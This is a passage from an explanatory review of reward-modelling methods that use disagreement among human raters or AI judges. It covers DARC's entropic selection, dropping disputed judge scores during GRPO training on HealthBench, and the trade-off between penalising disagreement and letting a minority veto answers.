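DARC applies its penalty when choosing among finished responses, so it requires no retraining. The basic rule picks the response with the highest entropic value. A second version, DARC-τ, excludes any response whose entropic value falls too far below its mean. A third, DARC-ε, picks the response with the least disagreement among those whose entropic value is within 0.25 of the best.

Since new responses have no human ratings, the system estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's score shifts when the wording or formatting changes. Zou and colleagues compared this estimate with the spread of human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.41 after accounting for average score and length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest estimates, 64 were also among the 100 that divided people most, compared with 20 expected by chance. The 0.65 may be somewhat high, because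 Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement in the same analysis, is 0.31, which would normally go with a correlation of about 0.45.

In one test, Zou and colleagues scored candidate responses with three reward models and compared DARC's choices with those of ordinary best-of-N selection. On 100 prompts with high estimated disagreement, DARC's basic rule had 38 wins, 57 ties and 5 losses against best-of-N when scored by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models. DARC-ε had 46 wins, 51 ties and 3 losses.

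This is weak evidence that people would prefer DARC's choices, because Skywork helped select the responses it then scored, and a reward model also identified the 100 prompts. The baseline sometimes lost under Skywork, so it can't always have picked the response with the highest Skywork score. It must have used a different selection rule, and part of DARC's lead may come from that difference.

The human evaluation, in which five people rated each response, is more useful. DARC-ε raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 out of 10 and reduced the average standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.55. The average rating rose from 6.73 to 7.62 for the worst tenth of prompts, and from 7.62 to 8.34 for the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement.

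The size of the gain is uncertain. Over all prompts, it is 0.52 points in two of the paper's analyses but 0.13 in a third. For the most disputed fifth of prompts, the three figures are 0.72, 1.04 and 0.35. All of these estimates favor DARC-ε, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any single estimate of its size.

Sorting prompts by disagreement may also inflate the gains in the most disputed group. When ratings average between 7 and 8 out of 10, a large spread usually means a few are very low. Some prompts will land in that group because the baseline response happened to get a harsh rater, and a second response of equal quality would then look better. Using one set of raters to sort the prompts and another to measure the gain would avoid this.

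In one published example, the question was whether the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, a US agency, is a violation against the American people. The baseline's answer argued that it is and received ratings of 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC chose a calmer account of the agency's legal status, which received 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7, raising the mean from 5.0 to 7.2. In their comments, some raters judged the answers by how neutral an assistant should be, so the ratings may measure expected conduct as well as personal preference. If the numbered raters are the same people for both answers, the one who gave the first answer a 9 gave the second a 7, a drop that can't be seen from the mean.

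### Dropping responses that judges dispute

Another way to use disagreement is to ignore the reward where disagreement is high. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two language models as judges. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied graded preferences.) The judges scored each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the scores were used to train a 4-billion-parameter language model.

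The training algorithm, GRPO, generates eight responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the judges' ratings of a response differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the remaining responses, so it was neither reinforced nor discouraged.

They also weighted each judge by its confidence. Each judge assigned probabilities to the five possible ratings, and its weight was 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of that distribution. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so the judges get weights of 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

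The table shows the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
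| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges did no better than using the stronger one, while dropping disputed responses improved results for both pairs of judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping is the most valuable part of the method. But with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, dropping disputed responses without the confidence weights gave only 0.295, well below either judge alone. Dropping and weighting seem to work together for that pair, and dropping alone does not reliably help.

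The results at different thresholds raise further doubts. With Gemini and DeepSeek, on 1,000 sampled HealthBench prompts, dropping about 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330. Dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251, which the researchers attribute to losing too much of the training signal. Dropping only 2% also lowered it, to 0.273. Removing so few responses is unlikely to do that much harm, so scores probably vary between training runs by more than the 0.016 gain. The published ranges for HealthBench reflect variation among test prompts, not among training runs. On science questions, where Liu and colleagues trained each version five times, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, not a significant difference.

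Because both judges apply the same criteria, their disagreement is closer to measurement error than to a difference in taste. Dropping the items they disagree on is therefore easier to defend than dropping items with split human votes. But the researchers warn that it could discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem and the other misses it. As with filtering preference pairs, the language model also learns nothing specific about contested items.

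### Asking more people, or asking the user

Routing contested items to people avoids both problems, but the number of extra votes needed depends on the detector. The best detector from the HelpSteer2 experiment would have to flag about 325 of 1,000 pairs to find 75 contested ones. Collecting ten more votes on each flagged pair would take 3,250 votes, or about 43 per contested pair found. Picking pairs at random would take about 5,000 votes to find as many, so the detector saves roughly a third of the votes.

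Asking people to vote on flagged responses may be worthwhile when building a dataset, but it is much harder during reinforcement learning. A run with 20,000 prompts and eight responses to each produces 160,000 responses. Sending even 5% of them to people would create 8,000 tasks, and training would have to wait for the answers or continue without them. A developer could instead collect votes on flagged prompts between runs and use them to train the next version of the reward model.

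An assistant can also ask the user a clarifying question, which suits requests that are ambiguous or depend on what the user already knows. This does little to help with a political question when the user's wishes are clear and other people object. If the same detector worked equally well on live requests, false alarms would trigger an unnecessary question on about 29% of uncontested ones. The reward also has to change, because a judge that penalizes clarifying questions, as the WildBench judge usually did, would train the assistant to stop asking them.

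### Bland answers and the minority veto

Penalizing disagreement can favor an answer that everyone finds acceptable over one that most people love. In the example with the nine 9s and a 1, the entropic value with β at 1 is lower than that of an answer everyone rates 6. At this β, a minority can veto an answer, because if a tenth of raters give it a 1, its entropic value cannot exceed 1 + log(10), or 3.3, however highly everyone else rates it. With β at 0.1, the limit is 24, far above the top of the scale, so the minority lowers the value but cannot veto the answer.

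Large benefits to a few people also raise the entropic value only a little. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean value of 3.2 but an entropic value of −0.8 with β at 1, so an answer worth 0 to everyone would score higher.

DARC's human ratings rose on average, so the chosen answers were not blander in a way that most raters disliked. This does not settle the objection, because an average can rise even when a minority loses an answer it valued highly. Comparing each rater's scores for the two answers would show how many people lost out and by how much.

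One reply is to limit how much quality can be lost. If a system chose the least divisive response among those whose mean was within 0.25 of the best, it would keep the answer with a mean of 8.2, because the alternative's mean is 6. DARC-ε has such a limit but applies it to the entropic value, which already includes a penalty.

A more complete reply lets the rule depend on the kind of item. When a few low ratings come from people who noticed a dangerous dose in a medical answer, a strong penalty is appropriate because the minority is right. When the low ratings come from people who dislike nonsense verse, the mean rating is a better guide, or users could choose between styles. For a question such as how to discipline a pet, a developer may want a fixed policy whatever the ratings.

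This requires the system to recognize the kind of item, which it cannot do from votes alone. A gate like ArmoRM's could set the strength of the penalty for each prompt, but it would need labeled examples of each kind of disagreement and would make its own mistakes. Zou and colleagues normally use one penalty strength for all prompts and leave rules that vary by user or group to future work. Someone would also have to choose the subjects on which a minority can block an answer, and collecting more annotations would not settle that choice.
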